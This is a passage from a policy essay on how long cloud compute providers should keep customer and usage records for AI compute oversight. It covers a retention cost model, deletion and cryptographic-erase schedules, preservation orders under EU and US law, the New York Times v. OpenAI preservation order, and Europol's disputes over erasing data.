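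Australia's communications regulator took Optus to court and said its investigation had found that a coding error in 2018 weakened the access controls on two of the company's websites. Optus corrected the error on its main site in 2021, but not on the other, which it no longer needed. In August 2025 the Information Commissioner brought a separate case, alleging that Optus had not taken reasonable steps to protect the data. Shorter retention would have left fewer former customers' records to steal, though it would not have prevented the attack.

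A data breach can expose more former customers than current ones. In March 2024 the US telecom company AT&T confirmed that criminals had published data, apparently from 2019 or earlier, on about 7.6 million current and 65.4 million former account holders.

In January 2026 the French data protection authority fined the telecom companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million after an attacker gained access to data on 24 million contracts in October 2024. The fines were mainly for poor security and for telling customers too little about the breach, but the authority also penalised Free Mobile for keeping former subscribers' data for too long.

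Another drawback of keeping records is that people may use them for new purposes. EFF cites an Irish police officer who used the retention system to obtain a former partner's phone records, and Swedish attempts to use stored IP logs in ordinary copyright disputes. EFF also claims that British councils used data collected for fighting serious crime to pursue littering and dog fouling, but this example is less convincing because the newspaper investigation it cites was mainly about covert surveillance, such as secretly watching people. Tax offices, competition authorities and lawyers in commercial disputes would be obvious candidates to request compute records.

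Information about a company's plans loses value over time. A developer's chip-hours for last month may be valuable to a competitor, but the same figures matter much less three years later, after the developer has released the model and perhaps two successors. A founder's birth date or home address may remain sensitive for much longer. This is a reason to keep billing records longer than detailed identity records, as long as investigators can still tell which customer each billing record belongs to.

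Storage is a minor cost for billing records. For the 146-day run described earlier, a 100-byte line per day for each of the 20,000 chips would take up less than 300 megabytes. Staff time is a larger cost. The Commission's 2011 evaluation cited an estimate that an internet provider with half a million customers would have running costs of €9,870 a month for keeping the data and €28,960 a month for retrieving them. Retrieval costs depend mainly on the number of requests, so an extra year of storage may not increase them much.

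### Combining coverage and cost

A simple model can show how these considerations interact. Let a be the yearly value of being able to answer every inquiry, and k the yearly cost of each added year of retention, with R and m measured in years. The provider loses a share e^(−R/m) of the value because some inquiries begin too late. The total yearly loss is:

a × e^(−R/m) + k × R

The first part falls as the retention period gets longer, while the second part rises. It is reasonable to assume that it rises in a straight line if customers leave at a steady rate, because each added year then adds about the same number of former customers to the files. The best period is where one more day of retention would cost exactly as much as it gains. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives:

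R = m × ln(a / (k × m))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies if a is greater than k × m. Otherwise the best period is zero, so the provider shouldn't keep the records for investigators, though it may still need them for billing or tax. At the best period given by the formula, the share of inquiries that begin too late is k × m / a.

The two cases below are illustrations with invented numbers, and both assume a mean delay of one year.

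The first concerns the names, owners and chip-hours that a provider records for its 50 largest customers. An inquiry needs these records every two years on average, and having them is worth $20 million each time, so a is $10 million a year. Each added year of retention costs $200,000 a year, mostly because of the risk to business secrets. The best period is ln(50), or about 3.9 years, and 2% of inquiries begin too late to use the records.

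The second case concerns 100,000 small customers, of whom 20,000 leave each year. The provider keeps copies of their identity documents and their login histories. Once in ten years, a small account turns out to be part of a large run, and the records are worth $10 million, so a is $1 million a year. Each added year of retention adds 20,000 former customers to the records. If thieves have a 5% chance of success each year and cause $300 of harm per person, the expected harm is $300,000 a year. Security and other costs add $100,000, so k is $400,000. The best period is ln(2.5) years, or about 11 months, and 40% of inquiries begin after the records have been deleted.

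| Retention period | Total yearly loss: large customers | Total yearly loss: small customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 million | $1.00 million |
| 6 months | $6.2 million | $0.81 million |
| 11 months | $4.2 million | $0.77 million |
| 2 years | $1.8 million | $0.94 million |
| 3.9 years | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 5 years | $1.1 million | $2.0 million |
| 10 years | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |

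For the large customers, keeping records a year too long does far less harm than deleting them two years too early, so a legislator who is unsure about the numbers should lean towards a longer period. The opposite is true for the small customers, because keeping their records for five years is worse than keeping none. A single five-year rule would be close to ideal for the large customers' records but very bad for the small customers'.

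Doubling the mean delay to two years raises the best retention period for the large customers from 3.9 to 6.4 years, but lowers it for the small customers from 11 months to about five. The small customers' inquiries are then so spread out that each month of storage helps with too few of them to justify the cost. Late inquiries are therefore a reason to keep records longer only if the records are valuable enough compared with the cost of keeping them.

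The weakest part of the model is a, which depends on how many inquiries will need the records, whether the records will make a difference, and how much harm a successful inquiry prevents. The telecom evidence hardly helps to estimate any of these. If retention deters people from hiding large runs, a should include that benefit too. Former customers bear the risk of a breach, while the public benefits from the investigation. A retention period that minimises the total could still be unfair to former customers, or fail the EU Court's test of strict necessity.

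### A long tail of late discoveries

Under the exponential curve, few inquiries start very late. But the delays may come from two kinds of case. For example, 90% of inquiries might have a mean delay of six months, because an employee reports the run or the provider notices something odd. The other 10% might have a mean delay of five and a half years, because the developer hid the run well. The overall mean would still be 12 months, but a given retention period would cover a different share of inquiries.

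| Retention period | Coverage, exponential curve | Coverage with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 39% | 58% |
| 1 year | 63% | 79% |
| 2 years | 86% | 91% |
| 5 years | 99% | 96% |
| 10 years | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Short retention periods cover more inquiries than before, and long ones cover fewer. Even ten years, the limitation period for US sanctions cases, misses almost 2% of inquiries.

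The long tail of late inquiries can make the best retention period shorter. With the values for the large customers, it falls from 3.9 to about 2.7 years. By then the provider has covered nearly all the quick inquiries, and the late ones are too spread out to justify keeping records longer. This assumes that every inquiry is equally valuable. If each late inquiry is worth five times as much as a quick one, the best period is about 8.3 years.

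The choice between three years and eight may depend on how much late inquiries matter. They could matter more because developers are likely to try hardest to hide their most dangerous runs. Similarly, governments told the Commission that they rarely needed old telecom data, but that they needed it for some of the worst crimes. However, AI models become outdated quickly. Finding out who trained a model eight years ago may help punish the developer, but it will do less to prevent harm if nobody uses the model any more.

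A known retention period may also lengthen the delays that legislators used to set it. If providers delete their records after two years, a developer with something to hide could wait two years before releasing its model. Waiting would be expensive for a commercial developer, since competitors would probably have better models by then, but a developer that only wants to use its model secretly loses nothing by keeping it hidden.

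To narrow these uncertainties, an agency could record for each compute inquiry when the rental ended, when the inquiry began and which records the provider had already deleted. It should also ask investigators which records they would have requested if they had expected them to exist. Otherwise, compute statistics would have the same bias as the telecom figures and would make a short retention period look long enough.

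## How a deletion schedule and preservation orders work together

A deletion schedule has to run automatically, because most records reach the end of their retention period while nobody is investigating the customer. A preservation order exempts the records of the few customers who are under investigation. If the two work together, a provider can delete most records early and still have the ones investigators need.

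The provider builds a schedule in six steps, each of which can fail. It classifies its records, chooses the event that starts the retention period for each class, reduces the detail, separates identity data from usage data, destroys what is left, and proves that it did so.

### Classes and starting events

The four classes of record are too broad for a deletion schedule, which should treat the items within each class separately. For example, one customer's identity records may contain a company name, a scan of a director's passport and a year of login addresses. The company name is useful for years and reveals little, while the passport scan is hardly needed after the provider has checked it and would be valuable to a thief.

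Classification fails when copies of records exist outside the classified systems. A salesperson may keep a spreadsheet of the biggest customers, or a support engineer may paste a customer's name into a ticket. No schedule will delete these copies unless someone has listed where they accumulate.

The retention period for a customer's name can start when the account closes. Usage records need a different starting point, because a customer who pays by the second may rent chips on and off for ten years with no clear end to the rental. Their retention period can start at the end of each billing month, which works for every customer. If nobody closes an account, the period for the name would never start, so the provider can treat the account as closed after, say, 12 months without a login or a charge.

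### Reducing detail

The provider can replace most of the telemetry from a 146-day run with a daily record of total chip-hours and the highest number of chips in use at once. Without the second figure, a daily total of 480,000 chip-hours could mean 20,000 chips running for 24 hours or 40,000 running for 12 hours.

The provider has to run any test for training before it averages the power readings, because training can't be detected from the averages. It should also wait to average them until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, since nobody can correct a wrong total once the original readings are gone.

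### Separating names from usage

The provider can store names in one database and usage in another, where each customer appears only as a random number. A link table connects the two. Each database has its own encryption key, and different employees control the keys. Someone who steals the usage database learns that customer 48213 rented 20,000 chips, but not who that customer is. An investigator with a valid order gets only the suspect's row of the link table. In 2024, the EU Court allowed general retention of IP addresses for ordinary crime only if the data is kept under this kind of arrangement.

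Storing names separately from usage records protects small customers better than large ones. If newspapers report that a laboratory trained a model on 20,000 chips in the spring, anyone who sees the usage records can guess who customer 48213 is. Separation also fails if one administrator can use both keys, or if the provider deletes the link table too early. Without the link table, investigators can no longer connect the names to the usage records, but both can still leak.

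Some providers might replace names with hashes instead of random numbers. A hash can't be reversed to recover the name, but the same name always gives the same hash, so an attacker can hash every name in a public company register and look for a match. This takes about a second at most, because an ordinary graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second with a common method such as SHA-256.

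Salting, which adds random text to each name before hashing it, does not stop an attacker from guessing names if the provider stores the salt beside the hash. The attacker can no longer use a ready-made table of hashes, but can still hash each guess with the salt and check for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing the name with a long secret key, which the attacker would need to test any guess. The provider has to store the key away from the hashes. EU law still treats the hashed names as personal data as long as the provider can use the key to identify people.

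Secret keys make it harder to detect a training run that a developer has split between providers. If three providers hash the same company name with three different keys, the results don't match, so investigators cannot find a common customer by comparing lists. A shared key would make the results match, but it would also let every provider test guesses about its competitors' customers. It is safer for investigators to send a company's registration number to each provider, which searches its own records, but this only works if they already have a suspect.

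### Logs that the customer keeps

A cryptographic commitment lets the provider delete a detailed log and still detect later changes to the customer's copy. The provider writes the log from its own measurements, adds a long random number and computes a hash of both. It gives the log and the random number to the customer, then deletes its own copies and keeps only the hash. At one 32-byte hash per day, the hashes for a 146-day run take up less than five kilobytes. If the customer produces the log and the random number two years later, the provider can recompute the hash and see whether anything has changed.

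The random number is necessary because an attacker could guess the contents of a daily log, which may be little more than a count of chip-hours. The secret key for names is necessary for the same reason.

Unlike the developers' training logs discussed earlier, this log comes from the provider's own measurements, which the customer has had no chance to falsify afterwards. An honest developer can use the log to clear itself, but the customer can also lose it or refuse to show it, and a dishonest developer will say it no longer exists. The provider should therefore hand over only the detail that would mainly help the customer, and keep the totals that could prove a violation.

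### Destroying records and their backups

In September 2025, the US standards agency NIST replaced its 2014 guidance on destroying data with the current version, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). The public draft from July 2025 distinguishes three methods. "Clearing" a medium means overwriting it with ordinary commands, which protects against simple attempts at recovery. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but leaves the medium potentially usable. "Destroying" it means, for example, melting or burning it.

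A provider cannot destroy a disk when one customer leaves, because the disk may also hold the records of many other customers. Overwriting is unreliable because flash drives keep old data in spare cells that ordinary commands cannot reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the draft that cryptographic erase may be the only workable method for cloud storage. The provider encrypts the records before storing them and later destroys the key, which typically takes a fraction of a second regardless of the amount of data.

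Cryptographic erase only works if the provider encrypted the data before first writing it to the disk and destroys every copy of the key. Backups are the main danger. Suppose a provider backs up its customer database every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. On 1 August it destroys the key to a former customer's records. The July backups still contain those records in encrypted form, but nobody can read them unless the backups also contain the key. The draft warns against relying on cryptographic erase if keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it stored the copies. The provider should therefore leave keys out of its general backups and keep a separate record of every copy of each key.

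Cloud companies often keep encryption keys in a separate system from the data. According to NIST (2025), the final guidance clarifies when relying on these externally managed keys may be acceptable.

The encrypted records also remain until the provider overwrites them, and they stay secret only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. The provider should therefore let the old backups expire as well.

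The number of encryption keys determines how selectively a provider can delete records. If one key encrypts every customer's records for March, the provider can preserve one customer's records only by keeping everyone's or by first copying that customer's records and encrypting the copy with a new key. If each customer has a separate key for each month, the provider can keep the keys to the records it must preserve and destroy the rest on schedule. For 100,000 customers, a year of these keys takes up less than 40 megabytes.

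### Proving destruction

NIST's guidance includes a sample certificate of sanitisation, on which an organisation can record what it destroyed and how. A certificate helps guard against carelessness, but nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere, and a provider that copied the names beforehand could issue the same certificate.

An auditor can test the schedule by opening accounts for fictitious companies, closing them, and waiting until the retention period has ended. The auditor then asks the provider to restore an old backup and searches it along with the live systems. The schedule has failed if any of the fictitious companies turns up in readable form, but a clean result shows only that the schedule worked in the systems the auditor searched. The provider's log of deletions should list keys and dates rather than customers' names, or it will become a permanent customer list.

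### Who can issue a preservation order

Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, a judge, court or public prosecutor can send a preservation order directly to a provider in another member state, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* sets out. Other investigating authorities need a judge, court or prosecutor to validate their orders, but in an emergency they may send an order first and seek validation within 48 hours.

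The authority must name the user or give another identifier, such as an account name, unless it is trying to find out who the user is. It must also specify the category of data and explain why the order is necessary and proportionate. The regulation sets no threshold of suspicion of its own. An authority can issue an order for any criminal offence if it could have issued one in a similar domestic case.

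A provider that receives a preservation order must immediately preserve the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30 days, according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. The duty then ends unless the authority has requested the data in the meantime. Fines for ignoring an order can reach 2% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

Authorities can find it harder to obtain data than to have it preserved. They can demand subscriber data, which includes names and payment details, for any offence. For traffic data, they normally need a judge's approval and an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, although there are exceptions for cyberattacks and some other crimes. The Council of the EU explains in the regulation's recitals that the rules are stricter because traffic data is more sensitive. Daily chip-hours probably count as traffic data,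 because the definition includes the date, duration and size of an interaction with a service. A prosecutor might therefore be able to freeze a customer's daily usage records for a minor offence but not obtain them.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to have a similar preservation power in their own law. The United States and most EU states belong to it. Under section 2703(f) of the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can use this power by sending the provider a request, without going to a judge or showing any suspicion.

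| | EU e-Evidence Regulation | Budapest Convention | US Stored Communications Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | A judge, court or prosecutor, or another authority with their validation | The authority that national law designates | Any federal, state or local government agency |
| Condition | Criminal proceedings; necessary and proportionate | A criminal investigation and specified data, especially if there is a risk of loss | A request |
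| Duration | 60 days, plus 30 | Up to 90 days, renewable if national law allows; at least 60 days for a foreign request | 90 days, plus 90 |
| Cloud services covered | Storage or processing for users, if storage is a defining component | Anyone who holds the data | Storage or processing offered to the public |
| What follows | A production order or a request through legal assistance | A domestic order or a request through legal assistance | A subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data |

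The American statute covers companies that rent out bare chips more clearly than the e-Evidence Regulation does, because providing processing alone is enough to fall under it. But the American power doesn't cover an AI company that trains models only in its own data centre, because it offers no service to the public. Heim and colleagues want their oversight scheme to include such companies, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by acting as its own provider.

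The American rule on preservation orders is simple but has few safeguards. Orin Kerr argued in 2021 that making a provider copy the contents of an account is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and that the government therefore normally needs a reason to require it. His objection is much weaker for billing records, which belong to the provider.

The gap is more serious for training runs in the EU, because the e-Evidence Regulation and the Convention's preservation power are for criminal cases, and failing to report a large run may be only an administrative violation. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models without a criminal proceeding. A law that makes providers keep compute records for such cases should also give the responsible agency its own power to order that they be preserved.

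### What an order cannot save

Preservation orders cannot recover deleted records, which is the main objection to relying on them instead of retention. The answer is to require a short baseline retention period for everyone, so that there are still recent records to freeze. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the German government wants to combine its planned three-month retention of IP addresses with orders that freeze certain traffic and location data for up to three months.

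Preservation orders mean that the baseline has to last only until an inquiry begins, rather than until it ends. Suppose investigators first suspect a developer ten months after its run and need another 18 months to build a case. The provider would have to keep every customer's records for at least 28 months without preservation orders, but 12 months is enough with them. The records would still be deleted too early in any case that nobody suspects within a year, which was 37% of inquiries under the assumptions used earlier.

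Investigators also have to request the frozen data before the preservation order expires. How long an order lasts varies widely across the EU. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that it lasts 30 days in Slovenia, extendable once to 60, and 12 months in Austria. Germany has no specific procedure yet, although some lawyers think the police could use general rules of criminal procedure.

### The order that stopped OpenAI's deletions

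Private litigation can also suspend a deletion schedule, and for many more people. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations joined. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. According to an order in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the news organisations alleged that OpenAI had been destroying a significant portion of the conversation logs since the day the Times sued.

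On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws required it to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. She thought it was too early to weigh the order's benefit against its burden. At a hearing two weeks later, she stressed that the order was "not forever", Bloomberg reported in *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

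OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, routine deletion would have removed the most relevant evidence first. The same could happen with compute records if customers could have their usage records deleted on request.

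OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because the company never stored their conversations. For the other users it affected, the order covered data going back to April 2025, presumably because of the 30-day delay before deletion, which worked like a short baseline period.

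The parties then negotiated an end to the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), approved on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve new logs from accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains that the news organisations listed.

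The dispute over deleted evidence continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what their lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on the copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

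For more than four months, the original order affected stored conversations much as general retention would, because it covered users with no connection to the lawsuit. The later duty for listed domains is closer to an ordinary preservation order. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. A compute provider with separate keys for each customer could do this and offer a court something narrower than a pause on all deletion.

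### An illustrative schedule

Under the schedule below, the provider keeps most customers' records for a short time and keeps records longer only for customers near a compute threshold. The example threshold is 10^26 FLOP, from the revoked US executive order. A customer counts as near the threshold after using a tenth of that amount within 12 months. At 40% utilisation, that tenth is about 7 million H100-hours, or 800 chips running for a year. The provider adds together the usage of all accounts that share an owner or a payment account.

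| Record | Starting event | Most customers | Customers near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, company number, payment account | Account closes | 12 months | 4 years, including details of the owners |
| Copies of identity documents | Provider completes the check | 30 days | 30 days |
| Login times and IP addresses | Each login | 90 days | 12 months |
| Daily chip-hours by chip type and cluster | End of the month of use | 90 days | 12 months |
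| Monthly chip-hours and highest number of chips | End of the month of use | 12 months | 4 years |
| Telemetry | Each reading | 30 days | 30 days, then only the result of the test for training and short samples, for 4 years |
| Workload content | – | Not kept for investigators | Not kept for investigators |

When a customer crosses the one-tenth mark, the longer periods apply to every record the provider still has. The periods of 12 months and four years are close to the best ones in the earlier cost model, but that model used invented numbers, so I don't recommend these specific periods. The structure matters more than the exact lengths, and it resembles the EU Court's ruling on airline passengers.

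A preservation order suspends deletion for the customer it names. Suppose a small customer closed its account on 30 June 2027, so the provider is due to delete the customer's name on 30 June 2028. On 20 June 2028, the provider receives an order under the e-Evidence Regulation. It keeps that customer's keys until 19 August, or until 18 September if the authority extends the order, and destroys other customers' keys on schedule. If no request for the data arrives by then, it destroys that customer's keys too. A US preservation request received on the same day would last until 18 September, or until 17 December if renewed.

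Tax law will usually require the provider to keep invoices for longer than 12 months. They belong in a separate accounting system, but investigators may still be able to demand them.

### Testing the schedule on three customers

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 20,000 H100s from 5 February to 30 June 2027 and reports the run on time in July. The run crosses the one-tenth mark on 19 February, before the provider has deleted any of the run's telemetry. When the agency checks the report in September, the provider can confirm the customer's identity, the dates and the total of about 70 million chip-hours.

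The provider has already deleted the full telemetry, so anyone who later develops a better test for training can apply it only to the short samples. After June 2028 the daily totals are gone too, so the agency can no longer separate the main run from smaller experiments in the same month. These losses are minor, since the agency has had a year to ask questions. The agency's own retention rules apply to any copies it obtained.

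**A split run discovered after 14 months.** Another developer divides a run between five providers. Three accounts each supply 30% of the threshold and two supply 6% each, so the run reaches 102%. The two smaller accounts have different apparent owners and payment accounts. The run ends on 30 June 2027 and the developer closes all five accounts that day. An employee tells the authorities about it at the end of August 2028.

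| Record at the end of August 2028 | Three large accounts | Two small accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Names and payment accounts | Available until June 2031 | Deleted in June 2028 |
| Monthly chip-hours | Available until 2031 | Deleted by June 2028 |
| Daily chip-hours and login addresses | Deleted by June 2028 | Deleted in 2027 |

The investigators can connect the three large accounts if the accounts share an owner or a payment account, but they can no longer compare login addresses. The records account for only 90% of the threshold. That would be enough if the chips had run at 45% utilisation instead of the assumed 40%, so a measurement of average utilisation could decide the case. Otherwise the investigators need the two small providers' invoices or the developer's bank statements, and the employee may be able to tell them where to look.

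A preservation order two months earlier would have saved the missing names and the totals for June, but only if investigators could have identified the accounts. Keeping every small customer's records for 18 months would also have saved this data. The provider in the earlier example, which loses 20,000 customers a year, would then hold the names of 10,000 more former customers at any time.

Lowering the mark to 5% of the threshold would be better targeted. To keep every account below the mark, a developer would then need more than 20 apparently unrelated accounts instead of more than ten. But the longer periods would also apply to more customers who have done nothing unusual.

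A small customer, such as a researcher who rents one H100 throughout 2027 at 40% utilisation, uses about 0.01% of the threshold. If the researcher closes the account on 31 December, the provider deletes the last telemetry in January 2028 and the last login records and daily totals in March. At the end of 2028 it deletes the researcher's name and the remaining monthly totals, and keeps only the invoices.

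This loses nothing that an investigation of large training runs would need, but it can hurt other investigations. If the police discover in 2029 that someone had taken over the account to prepare a cyberattack, the login addresses that might have identified the attacker will have been deleted long before. Keeping them would mean storing the login histories of all small customers for years because of a few such cases.

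The researcher could also lose evidence that would be useful if, for example, someone later claimed that the account was part of a split run. The provider can prevent this by giving departing customers a digitally signed copy of their usage records to keep for as long as they like.

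## Records copied to government agencies

A compute provider's deletion schedule applies only to the provider. If the provider has reported a customer to a regulator, the regulator still has its own copy of the reported information after the provider deletes the original. The regulator may then pass the report to another agency with its own rules on how long to keep it.

### Following one report

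Suppose a laboratory finishes a large training run on 30 June 2027 and closes its account that day. On 15 July the provider sends a regulator a report with the laboratory's name, owners and chip-hours, and the regulator opens a case. On 1 March 2029 the regulator sends the report to a police agency that is investigating a cyberattack. Six months later, the agency's analysts write a paper that names the owners. The regulator closes its case at the end of 2029.

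| Copy | Created | What starts the retention period | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's customer records | During the run | The account closes in June 2027 | June 2031, after 4 years |
| Provider's copy of the report | July 2027 | The provider sends the report | July 2032, after 5 years |
| Regulator's case file | July 2027 | The case closes in December 2029 | December 2036, after 7 years |
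| Police agency's copy | March 2029 | The agency starts processing it | Review in March 2032, then every 3 years |
| Analysts' paper | September 2029 | The analysts write it | Review in September 2032, then every 3 years |

The reviews follow Europol's rule, but the other periods are invented. When the provider deletes the owners' names in 2031, four copies remain, and two of them have no final deletion date. Similarly, if the provider learns in 2030 that it named the wrong owner, correcting its own file does not correct the copies.

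EU law only partly links a company's erasure of a record to the erasure of a government agency's copy. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that erases someone's data under the right to erasure must normally tell the recipients of that data, but they do not automatically have to erase their copies. Under Article 4(9), an authority that received the data for a particular inquiry does not count as a recipient, so Article 19 does not require the company to tell it.

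### Why Europol had to erase data

Europol, the EU's police agency, mainly stores and analyses data that national police forces send it, which can include everything on a seized phone or server. Under its 2016 law, Europol could only process the personal data of people in certain categories, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants, according to JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals* (2022). But Riehle explains in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (2022) that some datasets were so large that Europol did not sort them into these categories. It still kept them, including the data of people with no established link to a crime.

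The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry in April 2019. According to the EDPS (2022), it admonished Europol in September 2020 because storing so much unsorted data put people's fundamental rights at risk. Europol took some measures but did not set a suitable time limit for sorting the data. The EDPS concluded that Europol was keeping data for longer than necessary, and on 3 January 2022 ordered it to sort each new dataset within six months and erase anything still unsorted. It gave Europol a year to do the same with the data it already held.

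The Guardian reported that Europol's holdings came to at least 4 petabytes, or 4 million gigabytes. That is more than ten million times the size of the daily billing records for a run on 20,000 chips. A regulator that receives only identity and billing records could therefore sort them on arrival. Telemetry or the contents of seized servers could still create the same problem Europol had.

Europol objected that the order would affect its "ability to analyse complex and large datasets" for national police forces, according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, called the risk huge. Their argument has some merit, because a name on a seized phone may seem irrelevant until another police force sends a second phone with the same name on it. But the argument applies to any data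 that might become useful later, so it doesn't justify any particular time limit.

### The 2022 amendment and the court challenge

An EU amendment to Europol's law took effect on 28 June 2022 and gave Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, or three years in justified cases. It also let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process data it already held, according to eucrim's *General Court*. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate* reported that member states considered this data crucial for their investigations.

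The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on existing data, arguing that they undermined its independence and in effect cancelled its order. In September 2023 the General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position. An Advocate General supported the EDPS's appeal in May 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) v European Parliament*). However, the judges ruled against the EDPS on 17 November 2026 (Baldari, 2026, *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*).

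Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical commentary from a Swedish digital rights group, notes that the Court decided only that the EDPS could not bring this case, since it had not formally lost any powers. The Court did not decide whether the amendment was lawful or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. Alexandersson objects that this misses the point, because the amendment made the earlier order ineffective.

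A compute provider cannot assume that the deletion rules in force when it files a report will still apply years later. The legislature can extend the retention period for copies an agency already holds, and the European Data Protection Supervisor may be unable to challenge the extension. The people named in a report might be able to challenge it, but they often don't know that an agency has their data.

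### What the 2026 Europol proposal would change

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the law governing Europol. At present, Europol may process data only on people in the listed categories, with some exceptions. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would require Europol to distinguish between the categories only "where applicable and as far as possible". It would also let Europol process data on people outside them if this was necessary and proportionate. Europol would have to keep such data separate, inform its data protection officer, and delete the data once they had served their purpose.

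The Commission argues that most datasets reach Europol unsorted and that a person's connection to a crime may emerge only during the analysis. It mentions no deadline for sorting in its explanation of the change. If there is none, the time limit will have gone from six months in the EDPS's order to up to three years in the 2022 amendment, and then to no limit.

Article 101 would keep the current rule that Europol must review at least every three years whether it still needs to store personal data. Europol must record its reasons if it wants to keep the data, and the data are erased automatically if it makes no decision. It would also have to inform the EDPS when it keeps certain data, including data on victims, witnesses, health or religion, for more than five years.

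Under the proposal, a member state that erases data it has sent to Europol must tell Europol, which must then erase its own copy unless it has additional information showing why it still needs the data. If Europol keeps the data, it must explain its decision to the member state. The same applies to data from EU bodies, other countries and international organisations, but the relevant article does not mention companies. If a compute provider sent records directly to Europol and later deleted its own, the article would not require Europol to reconsider keeping its copy.

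Other articles would create more copies or control where they go:

- National authorities could use Europol's system to exchange information with companies. If the crime falls within Europol's remit, they would have to give Europol a copy (Article 96(9)). A provider that answered one country's police through this system would therefore also add to Europol's files.
- Other EU bodies could search Europol's data through a system that shows only whether there is a match (Article 80). This avoids copying entire files, although a match may lead to a request for the underlying data.
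- Countries outside the EU, international organisations and companies could not pass on data from Europol without its explicit permission (Article 91(6)).
- When Europol corrects or erases data after a request from the person concerned, it would have to notify those it had sent the data to, and they would have to do the same (Article 106(7)). Article 101 contains no such duty for data that Europol deletes because it no longer needs them.

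Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, criticises the Commission for expanding Europol's powers without fixing existing gaps in the agency's accountability. The Protect Not Surveil coalition, writing in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), objects that the proposed reform weakens important data protection safeguards. Documents listed by the Austrian Parliament show that the Council was still working on the text in October 2026.

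### Why US agencies may not delete early

The 2024 US cloud proposal would leave most identity records with the provider but send reports on large training runs to the Commerce Department. Within 15 days of learning of such a run by a foreign customer, the provider would have to report:

- the customer's identifying details, including login IP addresses;
- the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip;
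- how the customer protects the model's weights, and any security incidents.

The proposal's two-year retention period covers the provider's records, not the Department's copy of a report. Information that a US agency receives in the course of its work generally becomes a federal record. The agency may then destroy it only under a records schedule, which lists types of record and how long to keep each. The agency drafts the schedule, the National Archives invites public comment, and the head of the Archives must approve it (44 U.S.C. 3303a).

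If no schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent until the National Archives approves a retention period (36 CFR 1220.18). A lawsuit or a pending freedom of information request can require an agency to keep a record past its scheduled period. An official who deletes a laboratory's report early to protect its secrets could therefore break the law. Deliberately and unlawfully destroying federal records is punishable by up to three years in prison.

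There appears to be no federal schedule specifically for AI or compute reports. The Commerce Department never adopted the 2024 reporting duty, so it has no such reports to schedule. Some existing schedules are broad, and licence applications under the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips probably fall under the Bureau of Industry and Security's schedule for export licences. But if Congress or an agency created a new reporting duty without preparing a schedule, the reports might have no deletion date.

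The Privacy Act of 1974 generally limits agencies to keeping information about individuals that is relevant and necessary for their work, but it protects only US citizens and permanent residents. It would not help most of the people in the reports, because the 2024 proposal is about foreign customers.

The American rules are mainly meant to keep officials from destroying evidence of what the government did, and the European rules to prevent unnecessary storage. A new law on compute reports could serve both aims by requiring the agency to have an approved retention schedule, with a maximum period for keeping personal data, before it accepts the first report.

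### Three ways to divide the records

A legislature could let the agency keep the full report, let it keep only its finding, or leave the record with the provider until the agency asks for it. To compare these designs, suppose providers must report every customer who uses more than a tenth of the compute threshold. In 2027 one customer uses 30% of the threshold, and the agency finds no violation. In 2032 a former employee tells the agency that the work was part of a run split between several providers.

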